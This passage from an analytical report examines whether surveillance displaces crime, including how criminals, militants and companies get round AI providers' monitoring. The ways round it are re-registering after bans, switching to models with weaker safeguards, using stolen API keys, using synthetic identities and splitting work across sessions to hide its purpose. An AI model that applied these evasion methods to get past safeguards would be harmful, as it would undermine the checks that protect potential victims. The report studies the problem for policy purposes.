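The phone studies didn't test the wider claim that surveillance pushes groups to attack the systems it depends on, such as electricity and data centres, or infrastructure in general. Iraq offers some evidence against it. Insurgents there frequently attacked water and electricity systems, which did little to expose them, but spared the phone network, which helped US forces find and kill several of their leaders. If they had attacked infrastructure mainly to escape surveillance, we would expect the opposite pattern.

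Power networks can also survive when a militant group earns money from them, because destroying them would cut its income. The Express Tribune reports that the Taliban in Afghanistan collected electricity and phone bills in return for leaving pylons and masts alone. The state power company estimated that it lost about 5 million afghani a year in diverted payments.

A blackout is also a poor way to disable cameras. It would stop some of them, but those with backup power would keep running, and homes, clinics and the group's own equipment would lose power. In the model, harming civilians in this way would lower n, their preference for the rebels, and so reduce how much violence they would tolerate. The Afghan findings on tips are consistent with this, since people informed more after insurgents hurt bystanders.

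Water systems are even less useful targets for evading surveillance, because damaging them would barely affect most of it. If a group under surveillance did attack the water supply, it would more likely be to take revenge, extort someone or pressure the government than to escape detection.

Data centres are more closely connected to AI surveillance, since they can store the footage and run the software that searches it. But a local gang would rarely know which building held the records about it, and the operator may keep copies elsewhere. An attack would also draw far more police attention than the gang had before. A state or a well-organized militant group might accept the consequences during a war, when even a few hours of confusion could be valuable.

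Many people who attack power systems have aims unrelated to surveillance. In 2025 an American jury convicted Brandon Russell, the founder of a neo-Nazi group, of conspiring to attack electricity substations around Baltimore. Prosecutors said he wanted to bring about social collapse. Other attackers may have different motives, but because some have motives like his, a rise in attacks on the grid would be weak evidence that groups are reacting to cameras.

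Surveillance may lead groups to attack power, water or data centres, but this is unproven. Testing it would require the attackers' own reasons and a comparison with similar groups under lighter monitoring, and no one has yet collected both. The evidence is much stronger for phone towers, because the Taliban and Boko Haram both gave tracking as their reason for attacking them.

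## Whether surveillance is driving criminal and militant use of AI

Unlike the Taliban and Boko Haram, fraudsters and hackers who use AI rarely explain themselves, so outsiders have to infer their motives, mostly from what they use it for. By late 2026, police agencies and AI companies had documented a lot of criminal use. Most of it was for making money with fewer people, and only a smaller part was a direct response to surveillance, meant to get past identity checks and other monitoring.

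### Making money

Europol's *European Union Serious and Organised Crime Threat Assessment* (2025) was an early official warning about criminal use of AI. According to MCAC's *Europol warns of AI-driven crime threats*, the agency found gangs using AI to write messages in several languages, impersonate people and expand more cheaply, while becoming harder to detect. Europol's *The evolving threat landscape* (2026) calls fraud the fastest-growing area of organized crime and describes voice bots that phone possible victims first, so that human fraudsters talk only to the promising ones.

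INTERPOL's *Global Financial Fraud Threat Assessment* (2026) also describes voice cloning from as little as ten seconds of audio, and fake kidnappings, in which criminals send a family AI-generated pictures of a relative and demand a ransom. It repeats an estimate from Chainalysis, a company that sells cryptocurrency tracing, that AI-enabled fraud is 4.5 times as profitable as other fraud. Even if the estimate is right, it doesn't show that AI caused the difference, because large, well-run scam groups are probably the most likely to buy AI tools and may have made more money anyway.

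The AI companies' own cases give more detail about what the tools do. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese app studio that used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to run fake profiles on more than 20 dating apps. Over two weeks in April 2026, the studio used more than 4,700 fake personas to send about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 people. If a worker can write 500 messages a day, the studio would have needed about 340 workers to write that many by hand. It still hired some people for live video calls, which Claude couldn't do.

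OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a similar use of ChatGPT by a scam that probably ran from Cambodia and advertised a fake dating service to young men in Indonesia. The group used a chatbot as a flirtatious receptionist, and used ChatGPT to translate between its Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking staff. At least one scam worker in Cambodia gave "scammer" as an occupation when asking ChatGPT for tax advice, which someone very worried about being watched would not have done.

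OpenAI thinks that targeted advertising did a lot to bring in victims, and that AI-generated content was not decisive in the cases it studied. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) found that groups added AI to their existing methods instead of building new schemes around it. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as to run them, though the company can't count the scams it fails to notice.

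Hackers seem to have gained more from AI. Anthropic banned accounts belonging to suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group that steals data and demands money not to publish it. One affiliate broke into a software provider and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. The hackers also claimed they could control the current in the home car chargers of an energy company's customers.

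In a separate analysis of 832 accounts banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic found that attackers were using AI in the later and more complex stages of their operations. That suggests AI is replacing scarce skill as well as routine labour.

### Propaganda, recruitment and weapons

Militant groups have used AI most visibly for propaganda. Tech Against Terrorism, a nonprofit that tracks extremists' use of technology, reported in *Early terrorist experimentation with generative artificial intelligence services* (2023) that it had archived more than 5,000 pieces of AI-generated content from terrorist and extremist channels. After the attack on a Moscow concert hall in March 2024, Islamic State supporters circulated a news bulletin read by an AI-generated presenter. A synthetic presenter lets a few volunteers produce something that looks like television.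 That is a more obvious attraction than hiding the identity of whoever made the video, which militants have done for decades with masks and voice-overs.

It is harder to tell whether such material persuades anyone. OpenAI found that some AI-generated posts from influence campaigns had tens of thousands of views, while others from the same batch had almost none. The difference seemed to depend mainly on how popular the posting accounts were. Those campaigns mostly served states, but a militant group with few followers would also struggle to get views.

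AI may be more useful for recruiting people by private message. Anthropic describes a China-based operation that tried to recruit people in Syria. The operator spoke no Arabic and used Claude to write messages in Syrian dialect, translate replies as they came in and check whether the deception was convincing. A state was probably behind this operation too, but a militant recruiter with no one who speaks the local language could do something similar.

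The closest case to militant weapons development is a cell in northern Yemen that used Claude in place of software engineers while working on guided rockets and missiles. Its members test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude why it had failed. Anthropic has no evidence that they fielded a working weapon. The cell hid its purpose from Anthropic and split the work across many sessions so that it could keep using Claude, but nothing in the case suggests that surveillance pushed its members into building missiles.

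Militants can also use fraud to pay for violence. INTERPOL reports that a fraudulent cryptocurrency trading platform cost more than 100,000 victims an estimated $562 million, and that investigators found possible links between several of its large accounts and terrorist financing in Central Africa. INTERPOL doesn't mention AI in its account of the case. But AI could increase militant violence by making such schemes more profitable, even if militants don't use it themselves.

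### False identities

Banks, phone companies and cryptocurrency exchanges often have to verify their customers' identities. A new customer may have to photograph an identity document and then look into a phone camera, so that software can compare the two faces. This counts as AI surveillance in the broad sense, because software identifies a person and links them to later transactions. AI can now supply the face, document or video for a synthetic identity, which mixes real and invented details.

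INTERPOL's member countries have reported more of this kind of fraud, and INTERPOL says that criminal markets sell kits containing AI-generated video, cloned voices and biometric data. Anthropic (2025) had already described an AI-powered service that supplied synthetic identities. Its 2026 report describes a Russian-speaking criminal whose automated system opened accounts on exchanges and marketplaces, got them through identity checks and stored them for later use. These cases show that some attempts succeed, but not how many fail.

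Even here, motives can differ. Someone who opens an account in an invented name may want to launder money without the police tracing it, which is a response to surveillance. Or they may want to take out a loan and disappear, in which case the identity check is simply an obstacle to theft. The attempt to fool the camera looks the same in both cases, so a bank could tell them apart only by seeing what happened to the account afterwards.

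Many criminals get past identity checks without AI. In October 2025 police arrested seven Latvians who ran a service using 40,000 SIM cards, linked to phone numbers registered to people from more than 80 countries. Europol says customers of the service created more than 49 million online accounts. INTERPOL describes a South American gang that forged fingerprints with laser equipment. The Russian-speaking criminal described by Anthropic also tricked victims into completing genuine identity checks, then took over the verified sessions. Criminals have little reason to use synthetic faces where these methods are cheaper and more reliable.

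An identity check could increase AI misuse while reducing crime. To use invented numbers, suppose criminals open 1,000 false accounts a month at a bank that doesn't check faces. After the bank introduces a check, the number falls to 400, of which 250 use real people's identities and 150 use synthetic faces. The check prevents 600 false accounts a month, but anyone who counted only AI misuse would see a rise from zero to 150 cases and think the check had made things worse.

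If better software later lets criminals open another 700 accounts a month with synthetic faces, the total reaches 1,100 and the benefit is gone. Criminals would still be using synthetic faces at this bank because of the check, but they would be opening so many accounts because the software had improved.

### Testing whether surveillance is the cause

Identity checks clearly cause some AI misuse, because criminals need a synthetic face to open an account only if opening it involves a face check. It is much less clear that cameras, plate readers or phone tracking have pushed criminals into AI-assisted fraud or hacking. If these tools had done so, AI misuse should have risen first among the most heavily watched groups.

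The locations of scam centres don't fit that prediction very well. The compounds first spread in Southeast Asia, and INTERPOL now reports others in the Middle East, Central America and West Africa. Traffickers have brought people from nearly 80 countries into them, often using fake job advertisements. A compound that confines large numbers of workers is hard to hide, so scam centres seem to depend more on weak or corrupt local policing than on evading good surveillance.

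The UN Office on Drugs and Crime's *Inflection Point* (2025) describes police crackdowns in Southeast Asia scattering scam centres into remote areas and other regions. The groups involved were already committing fraud, and their relocation doesn't show that the crackdowns made them take up AI.

International police data are too crude to show whether surveillance is driving criminal and militant groups to use AI. INTERPOL's fraud-related notices and alerts rose by 54% worldwide between 2024 and 2025, and by 60% in Africa. But they cover all kinds of fraud, and their number depends on how often police forces ask each other for help. Researchers would also need to know how closely each group was watched in the country it worked from, which may be far from its victims. INTERPOL expects more fraud, but the reasons it gives do not include a comparison of AI misuse by heavily and lightly watched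 groups.

Offenders' own words would be better evidence. Police obtained the messages from EncroChat, Sky ECC and ANOM in 2021 or earlier, before ChatGPT was released, so those messages can't be evidence of why criminals started using tools like it. Messages seized from later services, such as MATRIX, might be. The prompts in OpenAI's scam cases are about translation, sales and getting more money out of victims, though scammers would have little reason to tell a chatbot why they chose fraud.

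Europol names monitoring as a cause when it thinks monitoring has changed how criminals work. It describes fraud networks' move to their own servers as a countermeasure against police access to data, and calls the prominence of phishing "a direct adaptation" to two-step logins. It attributes criminals' use of AI mostly to speed, efficiency and reach, but also says that fraud networks, ransomware groups and people who sexually exploit children use generative AI and bots to improve their security. So evasion is part of the explanation, but Europol doesn't say how large a part.

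Cheaper AI could explain most of the rise by itself. INTERPOL expects fraud to grow over the next three to five years mainly because AI is more available and barriers to entry are low. Law-abiding businesses also took up AI for translation, writing and customer service in these years, though they had no need to evade police surveillance. As in the smuggling example, surveillance may only have led some gangs to move into fraud sooner.

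Comparing different uses of AI would be a better test than looking at the total. Suppose a country tightens its identity checks, and over the next year police record a rise in AI-generated identities from 100 cases to 250, and in AI-translated scam messages from 200 to 300. If false identities had grown at the same rate as translated scams, there would have been 150 cases. The other 100 may be due to the new checks. This assumes that the two uses would otherwise have grown equally fast, and that police didn't start looking harder for false identities.

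### Drones in Latin America

Small drones are a useful comparison because criminal groups adopted them over roughly the same years, and the groups' reasons are easier to see. Mexican cartels were dropping explosives from commercial drones by about 2021, especially in the western state of Michoacán. In August 2025, Colombian officials blamed a faction of the former FARC guerrillas for a drone attack on a police helicopter in which at least 12 officers died. Two months later, police in Rio de Janeiro said the gang Comando Vermelho had used drones to drop explosives on officers during a raid.

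Rivalry is the most convincing explanation for Mexican cartels' use of armed drones. Cartels often used them against other cartels and the villages those cartels controlled. Once one cartel could attack from the air, its rivals had a strong reason to copy it. Drones also keep their pilots away from soldiers and cameras, but that is useful in any fight, so it doesn't mean that surveillance led the cartels to buy them.

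Other uses are closer to a response to monitoring. A gang can use a drone to watch for patrols, much as cartels use hidden cameras, or to carry drugs over a border fence or a prison wall. When it smuggles by drone, the gang has changed its method because guards and sensors have made the ordinary route harder.

Mexican cartels began using armed drones before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, so the war can't explain why they started, but it may explain why groups have become better at it. Many former Colombian soldiers have fought in Ukraine, where small drones carrying explosives became a standard weapon. In 2025, Intelligence Online reported that Ukrainian investigators were looking into whether people linked to cartels had volunteered in order to learn to fly these drones. An investigation isn't proof that anyone did, and videos from the war are available to anyone who wants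 to copy the methods.

Most of these drones contain little AI. Software keeps an ordinary commercial drone steady and can fly it home, and some models can follow a moving object, but a person usually picks the target and releases the weapon. By contrast, Anthropic describes a small freelance team in Russia that used Claude to develop a swarm of attack drones. The onboard software was meant to choose targets, including people, and order the detonation without human approval. The team tested parts of the system on real hardware.

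A cartel might want that sort of autonomy if soldiers began jamming the radio link between its pilots and their drones. It would then be adopting AI in response to a defensive measure, though that measure would be jamming rather than surveillance.

### When AI companies do the watching

AI companies monitor their own users too. Anthropic and OpenAI use software to look for signs of misuse, investigate suspicious accounts and ban some of them. Users who want to carry on can open another account, switch to another company or hide what they are doing. The clearest examples come from researchers, AI companies and people linked to a state:

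| User | Obstacle | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Developers of an AI platform for virologists | Anthropic banned their accounts | They regained access within days and set up the platform to send biology questions to more permissive models |
| Alibaba, a Chinese technology company | Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts | It quickly moved its traffic to a second pool |
| Zhipu, a Chinese AI company | Claude Fable had strong safeguards against hacking | Its staff switched to an older Claude model and to another American company's model |
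| A person linked to Chinese law enforcement | ChatGPT refused to help plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister | The campaign apparently went ahead without ChatGPT |

The first three rows are Anthropic's account and the last is OpenAI's. Anthropic says that Zhipu's staff switched models expressly because they thought the other model's safeguards were weaker, which is unusually direct evidence of displacement between AI models. But Alibaba and Zhipu were trying to copy Claude's abilities for their own models, and could put far more money and staff into the effort than most gangs could.

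There is less evidence about what criminals do after a ban. When OpenAI banned a scam network in Southeast Asia, it also tried to make it harder for the group to return, so it evidently thought the group might try. OpenAI's October 2025 report describes a probable Russian influence operation that returned after being banned. These cases can't show what share of banned users return, and a company may not recognise the users who are most careful to hide their return.

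Some criminals use AI models through stolen API keys instead of their own accounts. An API key is a code that lets a program use a model and bills the key's owner. One ShinyHunters affiliate used a victim's stolen key for about three weeks, and a French-speaking political hacker ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. The thief uses the model for free, and the activity appears under the owner's name. Someone who only wanted to save money would also steal keys, so these cases are mixed evidence that criminals are responding to monitoring.

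How much a ban limits a group's access depends on how quickly the company bans the next account and how long the group takes to open another. Suppose each account lasts 30 days before the company bans it, and the group needs three days to replace it. The group then has access about 91% of the time. If the company bans each account after three days instead, access falls to 50%. If the company also makes opening an account take 30 days, access falls to about 9%.

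Asking for proof of identity can slow people down, and Anthropic now does this for some accounts that show signs of abuse. But it also gives banned users a new reason to buy synthetic identities. Monitoring AI misuse could therefore cause more AI misuse of a different kind, although these users would pay more and get less done.

Moving someone to a weaker tool also has some value. Anthropic describes a researcher outside the US who was planning risky experiments on bird flu. Its filters blocked such work on the stronger Claude models, so the researcher used weaker ones, which helped mainly with clerical tasks, data analysis and study design. The researcher carried on, but Anthropic estimates that the weaker models were much less useful than a stronger one would have been.

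The original company may still see the requests of someone who switches AI providers. Anthropic accuses two Chinese competitors, Moonshot and DeepSeek, of secretly forwarding some of their customers' requests to Claude. It says Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 in one ten-day period. One came from a user who Anthropic thinks was probably linked to the Chinese military, and it asked whether a man in surveillance footage was behaving abnormally. The user thought Moonshot's model, Kimi, was analyzing the footage, but Anthropic, an American company, could read the request. A criminal who left Claude for Kimi would have run the same risk, much like the gangs that left Sky ECC for the FBI's phones.

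### Open-weight models

People who run an open-weight model on their own computers don't need an account that the developer could ban, and the developer can't see what they ask. Anthropic banned a consultant who had used Claude to build a phone-surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service, but the system kept working because it ran on local models. A local model could offer the same protection to a criminal with the hardware and skill to run it.

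Many people who could use local models still don't. The Chinese law-enforcement strategy that OpenAI uncovered favours Chinese open-weight models run locally. Yet OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes Chinese operators using ChatGPT to write posts against American data centres. OpenAI says it can't determine why they used ChatGPT. The operators may have found it better or more convenient, and may not have been very worried about a ban.

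Europol reports that fraudsters frequently rely on public AI models after bypassing their restrictions. Criminal markets also offer models built or altered to work without such restrictions. Criminals don't appear to be moving in large numbers to models on private computers, but such a move would be hard to detect. If AI companies banned fewer criminals next year, safeguards might be deterring them, or they might have moved to models that nobody monitors.

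Developers can instead limit an open-weight model's abilities. Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The removal roughly doubled the model's failure rate, but it reversed only about a sixth of the improvement over the previous model, which had scored 33%.

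The effect was probably this small because hacking draws on general programming and reasoning skills, which Moonshot had every reason to keep. In support of this, Anthropic found that copying a strong model's reasoning can help another model gain dangerous abilities, even when the copied conversations contain little about dangerous subjects. Anthropic has a commercial interest in discouraging such copying, but the finding is plausible.

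Removing training material affects everyone who uses the model, including people who defend networks, but it doesn't require watching any of them, so it gives criminals less reason to hide than account monitoring does. They can still choose a rival model, or download this one and train it on the missing material. Moonshot made the weights public on 4 November and can't take back copies already downloaded.

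## How adaptation changes estimates of misuse risk

If a cheap technology, such as an open-weight model that nobody could recall, ever allowed one person to kill millions, governments could no longer prevent disaster by controlling the technology and would have to watch the people who might use it. This is the main argument for very extensive surveillance. It is a serious one, but its proponents have to account for people who evade the monitoring, take it over, or turn to something worse because of it.

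### Bostrom's vulnerable world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. For example, Bostrom imagines a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. He thinks we were lucky that real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce.

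Bostrom hypothesizes that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world changes in certain ways. He defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world GDP for over a decade. At present, states can't reliably stop individuals from acting or solve global problems together. A few people, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would also destroy civilization even if they suffered greatly for it.

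Deterrence can't stop these people, because they would act even if they were certain of capture. Bostrom thinks it plausible that they make up more than one person in a million, or over 8,000 people in a world of 8 billion. Monitoring that stopped 99.9% of them would still miss about eight.

Bostrom therefore describes a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a device around the neck with cameras and microphones, and AI interprets the recordings in real time. If the software detects something suspicious, an officer watches the feed and can question the wearer or send the police. Bostrom assumes, rather than estimates, a cost of about $140 per person a year, which would total less than 1% of world GDP.

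Such a system would take years to build, while a black ball might appear with only days of warning. Bostrom therefore considers building it in advance and leaving it mostly unused. He accepts that this "turnkey totalitarianism" would be risky, and suggests designing the system so that several independent bodies must agree before it can operate.

Bostrom treats the hypothesis as an open question and gives no overall verdict on surveillance. He told the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell that the paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance". But in the paper he does count protection against black balls as a considerable reason in favour of surveillance.

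Universal monitoring would also prevent one form of displacement, because there would be no unwatched place to move to. But every country would have to take part. Bostrom writes that if one person could start a pandemic that killed billions, it would be unacceptable for even a single state to opt out.

### Feasibility, takeover and abuse

Governments are a long way from that sort of agreement. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the UN Security Council to begin with narrow deals, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban*). Even this may be too ambitious. Lewis had already called proposals for such an agreement "disconnected from reality" (2026, *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*).

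A universal surveillance system would also be worth taking over, as Mexico City's cameras were for the cartel's hacker. Anyone who wanted to commit an atrocity under Bostrom's system would have a strong reason to get a job in a monitoring station or bribe someone who worked there.

False alarms are also a problem. If the software caught all 8,000 plotters but wrongly flagged one innocent person in 10,000, it would flag 800,000 innocent people, or 100 for every plotter. Bostrom thinks the public would probably support locking people up at that ratio after attacks had destroyed a few great cities. In his panopticon, most alarms would lead only to a question, which makes mistakes less harmful, but 800,000 is still a lot of people to question.

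In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković argues that surveillance could enlarge the apocalyptic residual, the group of people who would destroy civilization if they could. Ye Wenjie is a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who invites aliens to invade Earth after being persecuted in China's Cultural Revolution. Ćirković fears a cycle in which monitoring slides into totalitarianism, more people become radical, and their number seems to justify more monitoring. If the residual doubled from 8,000 to 16,000 people, a system that stopped 99.9% of them would miss 16 instead of eight.

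The novel doesn't show that this effect is real, and nobody has measured it among people who want to destroy civilization. It is plausible, though, given the evidence of backlash against other counterterrorism policies. Ćirković proposes deradicalization and a map of possible technologies, which would identify those that could destroy civilization before anyone develops them, though the map might also help people who want to cause harm. Ćirković accepts that mass surveillance could still be necessary if the world is unlucky enough.

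Hobson and Corry (2023) are more worried about who would be in charge, and argue in *Existential security* that security measures taken in humanity's name could serve a global elite and reinforce existing hierarchies. *Democratising Risk* uses the term "response risk" for the danger that remedies for extreme risks do more harm than good. These objections leave open how else to stop a lone attacker with a black ball, but they are good reasons not to build the system before anyone knows that such a technology exists.

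### Newer and narrower proposals

Most proposals from 2025 and 2026 involve watching particular activities instead of everybody:

- **AI users.** *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) supports identity checks on customers, so that companies can withdraw access from people who try to get round safeguards.
- **AI chips.** *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) examines ways to monitor how developers use them.
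- **Laboratory equipment.** The Belfer Center at Harvard proposes licences for sensitive equipment and checks on its buyers.
- **Disease.** The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, in the Atlantic Council's *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority* (2026), calls for AI-enabled disease surveillance.

Nouri (2025) argues in *To defend against malicious AI* that the US should go beyond containment and build AI that fights back against malicious use. US President Donald Trump has proposed an AI system to enforce the international ban on biological weapons, which has no inspectors. The New American's *Trump Pushes UN-Backed AI System to Enforce Bioweapons Ban* notes that the details were vague.

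Disease monitoring looks for pathogens, so it intrudes less on private life than monitoring suspects does and gives ordinary criminals no reason to hide. Attackers could still target it. *Violet Teaming in Practice* (2026) describes an expert workshop where participants took an attacker's point of view. They found little use for the AI under discussion in designing a harmful agent. They worried more that someone could corrupt the monitoring system to distract from a real attack or destroy trust in the system with false alarms. False calls caused similar trouble for the British tip line in Basra.

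*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists as a research question the conditions under which surveillance could prevent harm once advanced AI is widely available, and part of that question can be answered with arithmetic.

### Why prevented acts are the wrong measure

Suppose there would be 100 equally harmful crimes without surveillance. Surveillance stops 33 of them, but 21 reappear elsewhere, which leaves 88 crimes and reduces harm by 12%. Anyone who counted only the stopped crimes would report a 33% reduction. These numbers are invented, though the net reduction of 12% is close to the estimate for Ecuador's cameras.

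Now suppose two of the 21 turn into crimes that do ten units of harm each. The total harm is then 67 + 19 + 20 = 106 units. Surveillance has increased the total harm, even though there are still only 88 crimes.

Each escalation adds nine units of harm, and surveillance had saved 12, so it takes 12 ÷ 9 = 1.33 escalations to cancel the gain. That is about 6% of the displaced crimes. In general, if surveillance stops P crimes, D of them reappear, and an escalated crime does s times as much harm as the original, the break-even number is

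(P − D) ÷ (s − 1)

| Harm done by an escalated crime | Escalations that cancel the gain | Share of the 21 displaced crimes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 57% |
| 5 | 3 | 14% |
| 10 | 1.33 | 6% |
| 100 | 0.12 | 0.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.012 | 0.06% |

If eight towns use the same system and an escalated crime does 100 units of harm, one such crime in one town would cancel the combined gain of all eight, even though the other seven would each report a success.

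Evaluations are bad at detecting anything this rare. Even if escalation were at the 6% break-even rate, a researcher who traced all 21 displaced crimes would have about a one-in-four chance of finding no escalation. To be 95% confident that the rate was below break-even, the researcher would have to trace about 46 displaced crimes and find no escalation in any of them. If each escalated crime did 100 units of harm, the researcher would have to trace about 520.

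The same reasoning can favour surveillance. If one of the two offenders who escalated would have done so anyway because AI tools had improved, harm without surveillance would have been 109 rather than 100, and the 106 with surveillance would be an improvement. A system that prevents an attack that would have caused 100 units of harm also does more good than one that stops 33 thefts, 21 of which reappear.

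### What nobody has measured

Using this calculation on a real system would require at least these quantities:

| Quantity | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Crimes there would have been without surveillance | Estimates for reported crimes such as car theft, none for militant plots |
| Crimes prevented where the system operates | Estimates for cameras and plate readers, no reliable one for live facial recognition |
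| Crimes that reappear nearby | Estimates for ordinary cameras, which vary a lot |
| Crimes that reappear far away, online or as another offence | No estimate for AI surveillance |
| Share of displaced crimes that become more harmful | No estimate |
| How much more harmful they become | No estimate for AI misuse or infrastructure attacks |
| Escalations that would have happened anyway | No estimate |
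| Harm done by the surveillance itself | Financial costs for some systems, no estimate of the total |

The closest evidence on escalation is the rise in homicides along the Amazon's rivers, and even there nobody knows how many lives Brazil's policy may have saved elsewhere. Arrest counts can't show whether AI surveillance raises or lowers the risk of catastrophic misuse, and nobody can say with confidence until someone measures escalation.

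### Defending against someone who adapts

Economists and political scientists have studied how to spend a security budget when the attacker will respond to how it is spent. In *Allocating Defensive Resources with Private Information about Vulnerability*, Robert Powell (2007) considers a defender who must divide protection among several sites before the attacker chooses one.

In the simplest case, both sides know how weak each site is. Suppose an attack would cause an expected loss of 60 at site A, 40 at B and 20 at C, and each unit of protection reduces the loss at one site by one. The defender has 30 units. If they all go to A, the expected loss there drops to 30, but the attacker goes to B and the loss is 40, so the last ten units are wasted. Putting 25 at A and five at B is better, because it reduces the expected loss at both to 35. C gets nothing because it is still the least attractive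 target.

Powell also considers that the defender may know about weaknesses that the attacker doesn't. Extra protection at a weak site reduces the damage from an attack there, but it can also reveal that the site is weak. Powell finds that if weak sites are no easier to protect than strong ones, the defender should usually keep the secret by spending as though it didn't know which sites were weak.

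This approach assumes an attacker who watches the defences, can reach any of the sites and picks the one where they expect to do the most damage. That assumption fits a careful militant group better than a fugitive who wants to fly to Cuba. A defender who doesn't know what the attacker wants should prepare for several possible aims, and may do better to spend some of the money on finding out.

Ethan Bueno de Mesquita's *Politics and the Suboptimal Provision of Counterterror* (2007) adds voters, who can see some security measures but not others. Suppose searches at stations would stop six attacks there, but four of those would move elsewhere, so only two would be prevented overall. Spending the same money on undercover investigation would prevent three attacks of any kind. But voters see the searches and the drop in attacks at stations, so a government that wants re-election has a reason to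 choose the searches. The model implies that when attackers can switch methods, governments overspend on visible measures and should put more into hidden work that covers many methods.

Whether security measures should be visible or hidden depends on who the offenders are. For ordinary street crime, most of the benefit may come from visibility, as the Medellín cameras suggest. Hidden measures work better against determined groups, but voters can't distinguish a hidden programme that works from one that does nothing or spies on the opposition. Dragu and Polborn (2014) describe a similar tension. Preventing attacks seems to require permanent discretionary powers, which constantly challenge limited government.

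### Practical measures

**Securing camera and phone data** is the easiest measure to support. Governments can log who looks at which footage, restrict access to phone records and delete old data. This makes it harder for a cartel to find informants, without giving anyone a reason to turn to a worse crime. It also protects everyone else's privacy. The main drawback is that detectives will sometimes want a record that no longer exists.

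Powell's kind of model implies that defenders should cover likely substitutes together, but this is harder than it sounds. In the earlier smuggling example, with both roads watched, fraud returned 20 and disabling the sensor returned 15. If better bank security then cut the return from fraud to 10, the gang would disable the sensor instead. Police would also have to protect the sensor or repair it quickly before stopping became the gang's best option.

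Schneier (2008) summarized an argument that protection makes sense only when it can cover a whole class of targets and an attack on them would have very large consequences. By that standard, it is worth protecting the few control rooms that many cameras depend on, but not every camera pole. An article in Time applies similar reasoning to AI and argues that safeguards should cover chemical and explosive threats as well as the most catastrophic ones. Someone asking about a smaller attack may be preparing for a larger one.

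**Safeguards in AI models** can reduce the harm from each escalated crime, even when they don't reduce the number of crimes. In the worked example, cutting that harm from ten units to five raises the break-even point from 1.33 escalations to three. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) lists safeguards such as leaving sensitive material out of training data, screening requests and restricting access. It also reports evidence that filtering training data is not enough on its own.

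Refusals have limits too. *Model Capability Assessment and Safeguards for Biological Weaponization* (2026) reports Meta's claim that its Muse Spark model refuses 98% of bioweapons requests. How much this protects anyone depends on whether the model's answers to the other 2% would give real help, and on whether Meta notices a user who keeps trying.

A shooting in Canada shows how hard it is to act on what monitoring finds. In June 2025 OpenAI's software flagged a ChatGPT user, and the company banned the account after human review but did not tell the police. Eight months later, according to Canadian police, the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting*, 2026). OpenAI's Ann O'Leary (2026) wrote in a letter to a Canadian minister that the company had not seen credible and imminent planning. OpenAI later discovered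 that the attacker had used a second account.

The ban stopped the person from using one account but did not stop the person. OpenAI has since loosened its criteria for contacting the police, and says it would now refer the same case. It also promised to get better at detecting banned users who return. Nobody knows whether a referral would have prevented the attack. With looser criteria, OpenAI will refer more people to the police who were never going to hurt anyone, and some of them may stop talking to anybody about violent thoughts.

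**Measuring displacement from the start** would cost little compared with the systems themselves. In January 2026, the UK government announced that it would expand police use of AI and facial recognition (Computer Weekly, *Home Office announces sweeping police technology plans*). The government could draw lots to decide which areas get the cameras first. Researchers could then compare crime in the chosen areas, neighbouring areas and areas still waiting, over several years and across many offences, including fraud. They could also ask people arrested later whether and why they had changed their methods. No single city would have enough cases to detect rare escalation, so police forces would need to record it in the same way and pool their data.

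### Whether the cost to liberty is justified

In an interview reported by Scottish Legal News, Shabana Mahmood, the UK home secretary, described a vision for criminal justice in which "the eyes of the state can be on you at all times", comparing it to the panopticon, Jeremy Bentham's eighteenth-century design for a prison where guards could see every inmate. UnHerd (2026) interpreted her vision as including the general public, and objected that Bentham's contemporaries thought the design too cruel even for convicts.

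Mahmood's defence, quoted by Newswav, is that people have no true liberty if they are unsafe. The Conservative MP David Davis replied that facial recognition could lead to miscarriages of justice. Both could be right, because people lose some freedom if they are afraid to go out or if a camera leads to their wrongful arrest.

The worked example helps separate the factual disagreement from the moral one. When surveillance prevents 12 units of harm, a person who values the lost privacy at five units will support it, and one who values it at 15 will not. With two escalations, surveillance no longer reduces harm, so both should oppose it. People who regard privacy as a right may reject this calculation altogether, and better data on displacement won't persuade them.

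The disagreement extends to AI companies. Anthropic refused to let its models be used for mass domestic surveillance, which it called "incompatible with democratic values" in a letter quoted by The Washington Times (2026). But Stanford HAI, a university AI institute, points out that the public probably understands "mass surveillance" more broadly than US federal regulations do. A government could therefore keep a promise not to conduct mass surveillance while still doing things that many people would call mass surveillance.

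How much harm people see in a surveillance system also depends on what they compare it with. *Informing research priorities for distributed acoustic sensing* (2026) describes a citizens' panel on a technology that uses fibre-optic cables to detect vibrations. Some members saw it as part of a growing danger. Others, especially in London, thought it added little to the surveillance they already lived with. Each new system may add little, but people can end up accepting, one at a time, systems they would have refused together.

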